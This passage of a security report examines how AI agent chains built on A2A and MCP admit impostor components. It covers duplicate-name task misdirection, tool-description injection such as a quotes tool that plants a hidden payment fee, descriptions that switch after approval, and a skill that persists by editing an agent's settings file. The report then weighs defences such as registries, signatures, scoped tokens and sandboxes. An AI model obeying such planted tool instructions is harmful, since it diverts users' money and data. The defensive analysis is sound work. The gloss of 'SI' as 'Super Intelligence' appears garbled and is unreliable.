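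1. The same host, registry or broker has admitted both agents.
2. The attacker controls the name on one agent's card, as its owner or by having broken into it.
3. The lookup rule favours the attacker's agent.
4. A person, program or model later uses the shared name to send a task. A program that always sends to a fixed address is safe.
5. The genuine agent may see data or do things that the attacker's agent may not.

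The first condition rules out most attackers, because a stranger on the internet cannot exploit this fault against a firm that has never connected the stranger's agent. Firms are at risk if they take agents from marketplaces or business partners, or if they share a broker with other organisations.

How hard it is for a duplicate agent to get in depends on how the orchestrator finds agents. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways: at a standard location on a known web domain, through a registry, or from settings that a developer has written. When the orchestrator uses a known domain or a developer's settings, someone has normally chosen whose agent to use. Admission to a registry depends on whoever runs it, because A2A does not specify how agents register.

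An attacker can also exploit the fault through an agent admitted for a less sensitive job. A firm may vet a payments provider thoroughly and an exchange-rate service hardly at all, but once both are admitted, the fault lets the exchange-rate service receive tasks meant for the payments provider. Checking for duplicate names only at admission may not be enough either, since an agent's owner can change the name on its card later.

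### Seven affected programs

Kumar chose the seven programs because they had the fault. Each had to accept several remote agents, send tasks using a value derived from the name on an agent's card, and fail to stop when two names matched. Kumar also required proof from a test or a complete trace through the code.

Kumar tested the six client-style programs, which connect to each agent directly, using two dummy agents with the same name, a trusted one and an attacker's. The dummy agents either ran on Kumar's own machine or were stand-ins that recorded any call. Kumar had each program contact the agent by that name and noted which one it reached.

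| Program | What the name on the card becomes | Lookup rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python 2.8.0 | The agent's local name | First match, with a warning | Called the attacker's agent |
| Google ADK for TypeScript 2.0.0 | The agent's local name, in a standardised spelling | First match | Called the attacker's agent |
| BeeAI Framework 0.1.83 | The name of a tool for handing over tasks | First match | Sent the task to the address on the attacker's card |
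| UiPath LangChain 0.17.3 | The name of a tool | Last replaces | Used the attacker's connection |
| Mozilla Any-Agent 1.18.0 | The name of a tool | Last replaces | Reached only the attacker's agent |
| AutoDev 2.4.1 | The label on a stored connection | Last replaces | Reached only the attacker's agent |
| Solace Agent Mesh 1.28.8 | A registry entry, a message address and a queue | Shared queue | Sent the task to the shared address; delivery not tested |

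In all six client-style programs, the genuine agent received nothing. These results apply when the order of the agents favours the attacker, and they do not measure how often that would happen.

A program that standardises the spelling of agent names can create duplicates that weren't on the cards. For example, if it replaces spaces and punctuation with the same character, two different names can become identical.

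The evidence is stronger for AutoDev and Any-Agent than for UiPath and BeeAI. Kumar repeated the AutoDev test after giving the attacker's agent a different name. For Any-Agent, the two cards kept the same name, but the program used a separate local name for the attacker's tool. These comparisons tie the misdirected task to the shared name. The UiPath and BeeAI tests had no such comparison, though Kumar also traced the path through both programs' code.

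Kumar typed in the duplicate local names by hand to get Google's two results. Developers who connect an agent to ADK directly also choose its local name, and the Python version's documentation includes an instruction to make it unique, so a duplicate could be the developer's mistake. A separate part of ADK, which fetches agents from Google's Agent Registry, does take the name from the card. Kumar found this in the code but did not show that an outsider could add or change a card in a real Google Cloud project.

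Any-Agent's lookup rule came from OpenAI's Agents SDK. Any-Agent turned each card into a tool and passed the tools to the SDK, which by default warned about duplicates and kept the last one. A developer using Any-Agent could therefore inherit the fault without calling the SDK directly.

### One address for two agents

Solace's *Agent Discovery* explains why Solace Agent Mesh, which connects agents through a broker, could not tell two "payments" agents apart. Each agent announces itself by publishing its card, every ten seconds by default. Other components store the card under the agent's name, replacing any earlier card with that name. The address for sending tasks to an agent also contains its name.

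Two agents with the same name would therefore keep overwriting each other's entry. The task would go to the same address whichever card was there when the clerk's request arrived.

Kumar did not run a real broker, but confirmed that the program replaced the entry and sent the task to the shared address. Whether the attacker's agent would receive the task depends on which agents may read from the queue, whether the queue serves one reader or several, and which agent connected first. An attacker who cannot read the tasks might still be able to stop the genuine agent from receiving them.

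### What reached the wrong agent

The attacker's agent gets whatever is in the task, which may include documents, earlier conversation and information about the user. Kumar ran separate tests to see whether it also gained the trusted agent's credentials or tools.

Kumar's credential tests used made-up secrets that belonged only to the trusted agent. None of them reached the attacker's agent in the tests of BeeAI, Any-Agent, AutoDev and Google's two kits. UiPath attached a token, but it belonged to the host as a whole and went to a proxy that UiPath manages. The test did not show the token going any further.

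The main reason is that a host usually uses the attacker's whole connection, including its address and settings, and ignores the trusted agent's settings. BeeAI also rebuilt the connection without its original login details. AutoDev offered no way to set a credential for an individual agent, so its negative result is weak evidence about programs that do.

At the clerk's firm, a bank key stored with the genuine payments agent's connection would therefore probably stay there. But a secret that the orchestrator writes into the task would go to whichever agent receives the task.

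Solace is a partial exception here too. It attaches user information to each task, and this may include identity, permissions or access tokens. An attacker's agent would get a usable token only if the firm had included one and the broker delivered the task to that agent.

None of the programs gave the attacker's agent any of the trusted agent's tools, and none carried out a privileged action solely because of the duplicate name. But in UiPath and BeeAI, the attacker's reply went to a model with access to a tool on the host. Kumar replaced the model with a script that always used the tool, so these two tests show only that the reply can reach a point where a model might act on it.

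A real model might not follow such a prompt injection, though the older models that Triedman and colleagues tested often acted on false reports.

Kumar declines to give the fault a single severity score. If every agent in a chain is allowed to see the same data, a misdirected task may cause only a wrong answer or a delay. If one agent handles payroll and another looks up the weather, the same fault could expose every employee's salary.

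### Copied from the sample code

At least six places in the A2A project's sample programs stored an agent's connection under the name on its card. Kumar tested two of them, and both sent the task to the attacker's agent when it had the same name as the intended agent, but to the intended agent when the names differed. When Kumar made the code refuse duplicate names, neither agent received anything.

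This was the cleanest comparison in the study, because only the name changed. Kumar also searched GitHub for the exact line of code and looked at the first 100 matching files, which came from 83 public projects. Many were tutorials, workshop exercises or copies of the same sample, so 83 is not a count of vulnerable products. Tutorials may be one way the fault spread, since a developer who follows one could end up with the fault in a working system.

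### Seven programs that avoided it

Kumar also reviewed the code of seven programs in which a duplicate name could not silently redirect a task.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Semantic Kernel for .NET | Refuses a second function with the same name |
| Microsoft Agent Framework for Python | Refuses duplicate identifiers in a workflow |
| Google ADK for Java | Uses names that the developer sets, and refuses duplicates |
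| Google ADK for Go | Uses names that the developer sets, and refuses duplicates |
| Strands Agents SDK for TypeScript | Refuses duplicates, including names that match after standardising |
| python-a2a | Adds a suffix to the later name |
| Agno | Sends tasks by an identifier that the operator controls |

Refusing duplicates is simple and prevents misdirection, but an attacker who registers first might be able to keep the genuine agent out. The firm would then notice that payments had stopped, which is much better than sending them to a stranger. Adding a suffix keeps both agents available, but if the suffix depends on which agent connects first, an instruction addressed to one agent today could reach the other after a restart. Agno's approach avoids both problems if the operator assigns the identifiers carefully.

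Dev Leader's *FDRYMAF031*, documentation for a small set of developer tools, gives a good reason for refusing duplicate agent names. If the program silently picked one of the two agents, an existing workflow could "keep working while addressing an agent nobody intended". The tools therefore report the duplicate when a developer builds the program, and the program stops with an error if it finds one while assembling its agents.

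### Who should have prevented it?

Kumar divides the responsibility between the protocol, the frameworks and the operators who decide which agents to admit.

A2A requires every card to have a name, which Google Cloud's documentation describes as "human readable", but the card has no field for a permanent identifier of the agent. Oddly, each ability listed on a card does need a unique identifier, according to Google Cloud. (A2A calls these abilities skills, but they are not the folders of instructions that agents load.)

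In 2025, a contributor warned on the project's GitHub page that names were not guaranteed to be unique and proposed a permanent identifier. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. The guide's example cards still identify each agent only by name. Kumar found the same gap in the version of the protocol current in September.

The frameworks' developers chose to have hosts send tasks by name, which A2A does not specify. Some companies also treat names as identifiers, though the protocol does not. Solace describes the name as a "unique agent identifier", but the code in its documentation replaces an agent's card when a second card arrives under the same name. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, describes names as "the primary identifiers for agents within the network" in its *Agent Network Best Practices*.

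Operators decide which agents to connect, and a firm that connects only agents it fully trusts faces little risk from duplicate names. A firm that connected an exchange-rate agent only to look up exchange rates is harder to blame. It never agreed to send that agent its invoices. The framework redirected the invoices, possibly without any sign to the operator.

The frameworks therefore seem to bear most of the responsibility. Google's ADK is the best evidence, because its Java and Go versions reject duplicate agent names while its Python and TypeScript versions accept them, even though all four work with the same protocol. The protocol's designers share some of the blame because every framework has to invent its own way of identifying agents. One proposed remedy is to tie each agent's identifier to the address or key that the operator approved, since an attacker could copy a self-declared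 identifier as easily as a name. IETF's *AgentCard* (2026), a draft for a separate card format, includes globally unique identities among its design goals.

### How common is it, and has anyone fixed it?

Nobody knows how many working systems have this fault. Kumar picked the seven affected programs and the seven safe ones by hand, so the even split does not mean that half of all agent software is vulnerable. Kumar tested fixed versions of each program on isolated machines and contacted no live systems. Kumar reports no case of a criminal using the fault.

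Kumar worked alone, using OpenAI's Codex to help inspect code, check the test scripts and draft the paper. The tests and recorded results are public, so the work is easier to check than most vendors' incident counts.

The study mentions no replies from the affected projects, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Google had added "validation for unique sub-agent names" to ADK for Python in December 2025, according to NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v1.20.0* (2025). Yet in Kumar's test of version 2.8.0, from August 2026, the task still went to the attacker's agent. The duplicate name produced only a warning, which is of little use when an agent is running unattended.

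Google (2026) published eleven more releases of the kit between 10 September and 25 November, but its list of releases does not show whether any of them fixed the fault. A firm that uses one of the affected programs can test for the fault by connecting two harmless agents with the same name. The program should either refuse the second agent or keep sending each task to the intended agent, whichever connects first.

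## Proving who published a component, 2025 to 2026

A firm may still connect an impostor even if its software never sends one "payments" agent's tasks to another agent with the same name. To prevent that, someone has to tie each name to an owner before the chain accepts the component. Most attempts to do this since April 2025 have the publisher prove control of something that already has an owner, such as a web domain or a GitHub account.

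### A registry that only administrators can fill

Narajala and colleagues, who gave tool squatting its name, also proposed the strictest remedy. In a company that used their registry, no tool or agent could join a chain until an administrator had entered it. For the invoice example, it would work roughly like this:

1. An administrator vets the payments agent, either through the firm's security process or with a second reviewer, and records its address, version, parameters and the software it depends on.
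2. The orchestrator, which also needs an entry, logs in and sees only the components that the firm's policy lets it use.
3. The registry can sign each description, so that the orchestrator can detect a later change.
4. Before each use, the orchestrator asks the registry for access, and the registry checks the request against the policy.

This could stop all four kinds of false component. A misspelt or hallucinated name leads to an error because nobody has entered it, and a copied agent card is useless to an attacker without an entry. But the administrator still has to find the real payments company's agent, and a good lookalike might fool them too. A second reviewer would help with that, and with the rogue administrator in the researchers' example.

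The registry also gives each tool a trust score, for instance from 0 to 100, and a policy can require a minimum score. The score depends on how current the tool's version is, how serious the known flaws in its dependencies are, and how well its maker has fixed past flaws. Narajala and colleagues leave the formula to future work.

These inputs measure how well a component is maintained, which has little to do with who published it. A new fake built from up-to-date libraries could score well, and so could postmark-mcp, the email tool that worked properly for 15 versions. The score would be more useful against the archived GitHub server that coding agents kept installing from memory, because it has known flaws that nobody plans to fix.

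This approach makes the chain less open. Every new component must wait for a person to approve it, a bottleneck the researchers accept, and a chain cannot add an unlisted tool in the middle of a job. This could work for a manufacturer with a dozen stable tools, but not for a public marketplace with hundreds of thousands of skills.

### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry, which opened in September 2025, requires each server's name to begin with a prefix that the publisher has proved it has the right to use. It does not vet servers. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation.

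| Proof | What the publisher does | Example of a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub account | Logs in to GitHub, or publishes from GitHub's automation service | io.github.alice/ |
| Domain records | Adds a key to the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names | com.example/ |
| File on a website | Puts the key in a file at a fixed place on the domain | com.example/ |

In both domain methods, the publisher signs a message with a private key, and the registry checks the signature with the matching public key, which it fetches from the domain. To pass, a publisher has to hold the private key and be able to edit the domain's records or website. The DNS method also covers subdomains, according to the registry's description on pkg.go.dev.

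The registry now lets only the owners of a GitHub organisation publish under its name, whereas ordinary membership used to be enough. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, this stops other members from publishing or overwriting servers in the organisation's name.

The registry stores descriptions of servers, while the code stays on npm, PyPI and similar sites. To link the two, the registry requires an npm package to contain the server's registry name, so a publisher cannot list a package that someone else controls. The Model Context Protocol publishing guide warns that for remote servers, the registry verifies control of the name but not of the web address. Someone could therefore list a real company's server under their own prefix and perhaps point the listing elsewhere later.

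The prefix would have helped only partly in the postmark-mcp case. The developer could not have used a prefix made from Postmark's domain, but he could have listed the tool under one made from his own GitHub username. The listing would have passed the package check because the npm package really was his. Users who knew Postmark's domain could have told the difference, unless they searched for "postmark" and read only the second half of the name.

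The registry prevents exact copies of a full name, but an attacker can still imitate the prefix by registering a lookalike domain or GitHub account and truthfully proving ownership of it. The registry also does not stop anyone from copying a description. It limits descriptions to 100 characters, which leaves little room for sales talk or hidden instructions, but the model also reads the tool descriptions that the server sends after connection.

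Hallucinated names are harder to exploit if the model gets the prefix right, because a stranger cannot publish a tool under a real company's domain. This protection disappears if the model invents the prefix too, as some models did with GitHub account names in the tests by Spira and colleagues. Abandoned accounts pose a similar problem, since anyone who takes over an old username would presumably gain its prefix.

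At the end of November 2026, more than a year after it opened, the official registry was still "in preview", and its documentation warned of possible data resets. It also leaves others to judge quality. According to StackOne, which sells connectors for agents, other catalogues copy the registry's records every hour and add their own selection and ratings. A server's presence in the registry therefore shows that its publisher passed an ownership check, but not that anyone has read the code.

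### What the marketplaces require

Scopes like @company/ protect users only if the marketplace reserves them for their owners. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that ClawHub had not done this for every package already published, so unrelated accounts came to own 23 plugins under its official scopes. According to eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, Manifold, the security company that found them, counted 557 plugins with a scope out of 1,508, but not all of those scopes had a verified owner. Users could not tell from a plugin's name whether its scope had a verified owner.

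Manifold reported the problem on 17 June 2026. By 19 June, ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and added a formal process for name disputes, according to HEAL Security. But a dispute begins only when the rightful owner notices the impostor. A large company may have staff who watch for this, but the small payments company in the invoice example probably does not. The MCP Registry's check is stronger in this respect because it happens before publication.

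On skills.sh, the name of a GitHub organisation indicated who had published a skill. An ownership check would not have stopped the Paperclip campaign, because Karli owned the lookalike organisation that published the copies.

Like the administrator's registry, GitHub's own MCP registry avoids most of these problems largely because it is small. It lists only a few dozen official servers, but UpGuard (2026) observes that developers tend to search the large, loosely moderated catalogues first because those list the tools they need.

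### Signed Agent Cards

An orchestrator usually has to read an agent's card before it has any reason to trust the agent. The card contains the address for sending tasks and the login method to use, so anyone who can alter it can redirect the work. A2A added a place for signatures in version 0.3, and version 1.0 fixed exactly how to make and check them. From Ghumare's account of version 1.0, the process for the payments company would be:

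1. The company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a list on its website.
2. Its software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a set order and no optional spaces. Two programs can write the same card differently, and a signature only matches identical text.
3. The software signs this text with the private key. It attaches the signature to the card, along with the key's identifier and the web address of the list.
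4. The clerk's host fetches the card, puts it into the same standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

If someone has changed even one character of the payment address, the check fails.

The last step is weak because the host learns where to find the key from the card itself. An attacker could copy the payments company's card, replace the address, sign the result with a new key and include the address of a different key list. The signature would be valid and the check would succeed, but it would show only that the card has not changed since somebody signed it. Ghumare writes that signing solves the problem of card integrity but not the problem of identity.

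The host therefore needs to know from some other source which key belongs to the payments company. The firm might get the key with the contract or accept only keys from a domain it already knows. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, the operator also has to decide which signers to accept, which signing methods to allow and what to do when someone withdraws a key. Signatures stop none of the four kinds of false component until the firm has made these decisions. After that, a copied card fails under any name, even a correctly spelt one.

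Signing is also optional. The A2A specification permits signatures and recommends that clients check any they find. A client that did only this would accept a card after an attacker had removed its signature. The checking function in A2A's Python kit does reject unsigned cards, but developers have to add it to their programs. AG2's *Card Signing* describes signing and checking as separate options in AG2, a framework for building agents. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a guide to a tool that tests websites, gives publishers two fixes for a malformed signature, signing the card properly or removing the signature.

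Signatures also would not prevent wrong-peer dispatch. The payments company and the exchange-rate agent could each have a correctly signed card with the name "payments", and a host that looks up agents by name would still confuse them.

### An identifier that outlasts the name

In 2025, a contributor proposed a permanent agent identifier for A2A in issue 1014 on the project's GitHub page. The identifier would also stay the same if a company renamed its agents in a rebranding. Since an attacker could copy it, Kumar would have the host tie it to the address, registry login or key that the operator approved. The host should refuse a later version of the card if it no longer matches. The host should also establish which agent it is dealing with before it selects credentials to send.

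Even if the exchange-rate agent renamed itself "payments" or claimed the payments company's identifier, this arrangement would still send the clerk's invoice to the address the firm approved. But it doesn't help the firm decide whom to approve, so it would equally protect an impostor that the firm approved by mistake.

AGNTCY, an open project on connecting agents, describes unique identifiers for agents and MCP servers that a company could assign through the login systems it already uses, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID. Another design puts an agent's public key in DNS. According to Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, this proves only that the server at an address holds a particular key. It does not authorise any action or describe what the agent can do.

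### The Agent Name Service

The most elaborate scheme, the Agent Name Service (ANS), gives each agent a name built from a web domain and a version number. The three researchers who proposed the administrator-run registry also helped design ANS. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, April 2026) describes the second version.

To register an agent, its operator first proves control of the domain to a registration authority, using much the same methods as the MCP Registry. The agent then gets two certificates, files in which an authority vouches for who owns a key. One covers the domain and is the ordinary kind that secures a website. The other covers one version of the agent's software, so the operator needs a new one whenever the software changes. Finally, the authority records the registration in a public log whose entries can't be changed or deleted.

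A client can then choose how much to check:

| Level | What the client checks | What the check adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The website certificate | The server controls the domain |
| Silver | Also a fingerprint of that certificate in the domain's signed DNS records | A second source, in case a certificate authority made a mistake |
| Gold | Also the agent's entry in the public log | Nobody has altered the registration since the authority recorded it |

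The Gold check needs little data even when the log is enormous. The log's operator computes a short fingerprint of every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains, which it signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. A log of n entries has about log₂ n levels, so a proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 fingerprints, which is less than a kilobyte.

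Courtney and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company's payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a lookalike domain with a valid certificate. They explain that the payment agent cannot tell the supplier's domain from the attacker's because the most common type of certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain.

However, the basic form of ANS has the same limitation. An operator can register with just a domain, a version number, an address for the agent and a request for a certificate. Because the attacker owns the lookalike domain, they could supply all of these. The false agent would then have both certificates and an entry in the log, and could pass the Gold check. The levels measure how sure a client can be that it has reached a particular domain, but the client still has to know which domain belongs to the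 supplier.

Courtney and colleagues partly acknowledge this. The authority is meant to establish only who an agent is, and they leave its conduct to outside auditors and reputation services. An operator may also add a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for a registered organisation, which would tie the domain to a company. The code is optional, but if clients insisted on a verified one, the lookalike would be much harder to pass off as the supplier.

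ANS is better at exposing a change of owner. The authority checks control of the domain again at every renewal and new version, and must revoke the old registration if it finds that the domain has a new owner. The authority cannot see what software runs on the operator's computers. The log shows which version the operator declared, so an undeclared change like the one in postmark-mcp would not appear in it. Courtney and colleagues list stronger proof of the running software as future work.

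Of the four kinds of false component, ANS by itself prevents only exact copies of a registered name. Attackers can still use lookalike domains, copy descriptions, or buy hallucinated domains.

GoDaddy, where the draft's first author works, launched a service based on ANS in February 2026, according to TechAfrica News' *GoDaddy Launches Agent Name Service to Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026). It gives each registered agent a domain-based identity, two certificates and a log entry. As a domain seller, GoDaddy has an interest in a system where every agent needs a domain. The draft also warns that a company running both the authority and the log could forge entries with no independent check. The suggested remedies are to publish the log's signed fingerprints on an outside ledger and to have different companies run the authority and the log.

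### What the standards bodies have settled

Very little has been done so far to prove who published a component. NIST, the US standards agency, opened the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It consists partly of questions for industry, including how a company might identify its agents and how agents differ from other software. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a conference talk in November. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how agents can prove who they are and what they may do. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments, but has no project description yet.

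The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises much of how the internet works, considered a working group called DAWN on how agents find one another. Participants reviewed its charter at a meeting in Vienna on 21 July 2026, but the IETF did not adopt it, according to Hayes in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*. In the IETF (2026) minutes, one participant complained that the group would solve "the problem that is really easy", the part that fits DNS, with no plan for the difficult parts. The history of ANS partly supports that complaint, since knowing whether a domain is the right one is harder than looking it up.

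Agent identity belongs to a different IETF group, WIMSE, according to slides from another session at the same meeting. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft does not imply endorsement. ANS is an independent submission, and its April draft was set to expire on 15 October 2026. The proposal for keys in DNS is an individual submission that no working group has adopted, as its backers at Agent Community point out.

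### Is a verified publisher a safe one?

Attackers can also verify themselves under any of these schemes. An ownership check on the developer of postmark-mcp, Karli or the attacker in the ANS example would give a correct result but would not help the victim. The check might even do harm if users took a "verified" mark to mean that someone had checked the code.

Defenders of verification can reply that it hinders attackers even though it was never meant to judge honesty. It prevents an attacker from using the exact name of a company that has claimed its prefix. It also links everything an attacker publishes under the same verified owner. A single account published hundreds of the fake ClawHub skills, so a registry that tied every skill to its owner could remove them all at once and warn everyone who had installed one.

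How easily a publisher can be traced depends on how much its identity costs. A GitHub account costs almost nothing, as the MIOU operation's apparent batches of fake accounts suggest. A domain costs money and leaves a record with the seller, but the record may be false, and one diverted invoice can cover the price of a lookalike domain. A verified company code would be a much better lead, but few schemes require one, presumably because it would make publishers easier to trace.

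Preventing exact copies helps because users can sometimes tell who published a component. Nobody could tell from the name "postmark-mcp" who had published it. When the name includes a domain, the clerk's firm can compare it with the domain on the supplier's contract. A host can make the same comparison automatically if an administrator has entered the right domain beforehand. Verification will not help much when an agent searches for "a payments tool" and takes the best match, because the agent has no expected owner to compare with.

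### Reserving the names that models invent

Ownership checks work badly for hallucinated names because those names have no rightful owner. A registry can block the names instead, as Yuan and colleagues recommend for skills and Tschacher suggested in 2016 for nonexistent packages that many people request.

A short list could cover many of the names invented by a model that keeps repeating itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but it would cover fewer of those invented by the open models that Yuan and colleagues tested. The list would also need regular additions, since a new model may invent different names while people still use the old one.

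It is not obvious who should maintain a list of the nonexistent names that models suggest. A registry can count failed requests for such names without guessing what models will suggest, but by the time the count is high enough to notice, an attacker who has been questioning the same model may already have registered the name. A model's maker could find the names first by running thousands of prompts before release, but would have to pass them to every registry that the model's users might search. If the makers published the list, attackers could also use it to choose names to try on any registry that ignored it.

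Blocking names also hurts honest developers. Models invent plausible names, so a developer with a real tool for checking purchase orders may well want "purchase-order-checker". A registry could reserve such names for publishers who have proved control of a domain, and review their tools by hand, instead of blocking the names permanently. Prefixes would reduce the problem further, because an invented name without a prefix would match nothing.

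No registry or model maker appears to have taken on the job of registering these package names before attackers do, so for now it falls to researchers such as Eriksen, who registered "react-codeshift". Someone has to keep control of each name for as long as models and copied skills keep recommending it.

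## Limiting what an admitted component can do, 2025 to 2026

A dishonest publisher can pass an ownership check, so a firm also needs to limit the harm a false component can do inside the chain. The security company Noma advises firms to assume that threats will keep getting in. In a paper that Help Net Security summarises, it argues that nobody can vet every skill for hidden instructions, but a firm can control what an agent can do, how much it does without asking, and whose credentials it uses.

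This assumption is more realistic for some chains than for others. A manufacturer with a dozen components from known suppliers has a fair chance of keeping impostors out. A chain that installs skills from public marketplaces is much less likely to succeed, because some fakes, like the Paperclip skills, are harmless when they arrive.

Noma also treats its three limits as multiplying one another, so it considers an agent with powerful tools manageable if a person approves its actions. This works only when the harm results from the agent's decisions. Approving every action would not have helped against the MIOU servers, because they attacked at launch.

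Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave broadly similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). They list tool and agent "squatting" among the risks and recommend several overlapping controls. In one hypothetical case, similar to the invoice example, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

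### Credentials for a single job

A token is safer if it names the one service that may accept it, allows only certain operations, and expires soon. In token exchange, a component that passes work on gets a new, narrower token for the next step instead of forwarding its own.

An authorization server issues the tokens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the service that receives a token checks that the token is meant for that service and covers the request, then applies its own rules.

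The difference for the clerk's invoice could look like this:

| Step | With a forwarded token | With a token for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk logs in to the bank | The orchestrator gets a token for the whole account, valid all day | The orchestrator gets a token that can only request payment tokens |
| The orchestrator hands over the invoice | It sends the payments agent the same token | It gets a second token from the bank, which allows one payment of the invoiced amount to the supplier within ten minutes |
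| A false payments agent uses the token | It can empty the account | It can pay the supplier or do nothing |
| The false agent passes the token on | The next attacker has the same access | The next attacker can only make the same payment, and only for a few minutes |

The false agent still receives the supplier's details and can still report a payment it never made. If another false component has already changed the supplier's account number, the bank will issue a narrow token for the wrong payment, and the orchestrator will be the confused deputy. The firm could prevent this by taking the account number from its own supplier records.

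The bank would have to support tokens this specific. The example permissions in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) are much broader, such as permission to read files.

### What the MCP rules require

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 forbids forwarding tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) and the main authorization rules set out these requirements:

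- A host must name the server it wants a token for.
- A server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it.
- A server must not pass the host's token on to another service. If it needs to call one, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.
- A host must not send a server any token that came from a different server's authorization server.

A malicious server will ignore rules addressed to servers, so protection comes from the honest parties around it. The host asks for a token that names only that server, and every other service refuses that token.

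However, naming the server limits the token only if the authorization server supports that feature. A false server could direct the host to a real company's authorization server, where the clerk would see a genuine login page. If that authorization server ignores the name, the host might give the false server a token that works at the real company.

A false payments server can also ask the clerk for permission to use the bank account, as a real one would, and receive a properly issued token of its own. The rules then limit the damage only by holding the impostor to what the clerk approved.

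Much of the invoice chain lies outside these rules. Authorization is optional in MCP, and short-lived tokens are only a recommendation. Servers that run locally and communicate directly with the host are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead of following the authorization rules, and the environment is where hosts put most of the fixed keys in the Astrix count. The payments agent uses A2A, so MCP's rules do not apply to it.

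Even developers who want to comply may find it awkward. Glama's *ADR-005*, a design record for an MCP server that connects to the file-sharing platform Nextcloud, describes how the server had been passing users' tokens straight to Nextcloud. The developers planned to replace this with a single token naming both services by default, and to offer token exchange as an alternative. The default is presumably simpler, but its token is valid at both services, so a malicious copy of the server could use it on Nextcloud directly.

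Hosts should also start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a stolen token with broad permissions exposes unrelated tools, and revoking it interrupts all the user's work. Yet if a server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the host should ask for every permission the server lists. The reasoning is that a general-purpose host cannot judge which ones matter, so it leaves the decision to the authorization server and the user.

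### Isolation and outgoing connections

A narrow token does not limit a local program that can read the clerk's files. To limit such a program, the host has to run it in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files, networks and other programs. MCP's guidance recommends sandboxes for local servers but does not require them.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises treating any tool that runs through MCP as potentially high-risk, isolating each one with the operating system's security features, and denying it access to files or internal networks it does not need. It also recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filter that allows only specified addresses and types of access.

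Together these measures would probably have stopped most of the MIOU attack. The server had to download its malicious program from an unfamiliar address, which a filter could have blocked. Without access to the browser's data, the clipboard or a cryptocurrency wallet, the malware would have had little to steal.

They would have done much less against postmark-mcp. An email tool needs access to the email service and its key. The stolen messages were blind copies, so they presumably left through the same service as the real ones, and a filter that checked only network addresses would have allowed them. Software that checks each message's recipients might have caught the extra one.

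An agent carries out a skill's instructions with its own tools, so isolating the skill requires isolating the agent. The agent's settings need protection too. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called "project-init" that added an instruction to a coding agent's settings file. Every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. The infection would have persisted in any sandbox that kept the settings file.

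### What a person can usefully approve

Since 2025, MCP has required hosts with one-click installation of local servers to show the user the complete command before installing, warn that it may be dangerous, and let the user cancel. Delimarsky (2025), who proposed the rule in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, accepts that users may still approve a malicious command. This is especially likely with an impostor, because its command may differ from the genuine one by only a few characters.

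Only this approval comes early enough to stop a server that attacks at launch. But the rule covers only one-click setup, and MIOU's victims had to copy a project from GitHub and connect it themselves.

Approving individual calls has other weaknesses. Beretta, Carlock and Pease observe in *MCP Tools* that agent users now tend to accept tool calls wholesale. They also give an example of a tool for inspirational quotes whose description contains an instruction to add a small hidden fee to payments made with another tool. Nobody calls the quotes tool, so the user never gets a request to approve it and could notice the fraud only in the payment details.

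A server may also change after a person approves it. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without triggering another approval request. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new description led the host to expose messages from a genuine WhatsApp connector.

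Approval works better for a few important actions that a person can judge. The six agencies recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Noma would let an agent that only reads data work fairly freely but require approval for nearly everything done by an agent that can run any code.

Paying the invoice is a good candidate. If the bank shows the clerk the supplier's account number and the amount on its own screen, the clerk can check them against the firm's records. A false payments agent cannot change that screen, so the clerk can spot a wrong payment without knowing anything about the agent.

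### Fixing the version

A firm can review a component once and then refuse any other version. The most reliable way to do this is to record the component's hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the host can detect a replacement even if it has the same name and version number.

A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to one of its 15 clean versions would never have received the malicious one. But pinning also preserves flaws, such as the known ones in the archived GitHub server, so someone has to review updates regularly.

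With a remote server, the user has no local file to check. The server's operator can change the tool descriptions at any time, as Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out. A host could store a hash of the descriptions and ask for approval again when they change, but this would not reveal changes to the program behind them.

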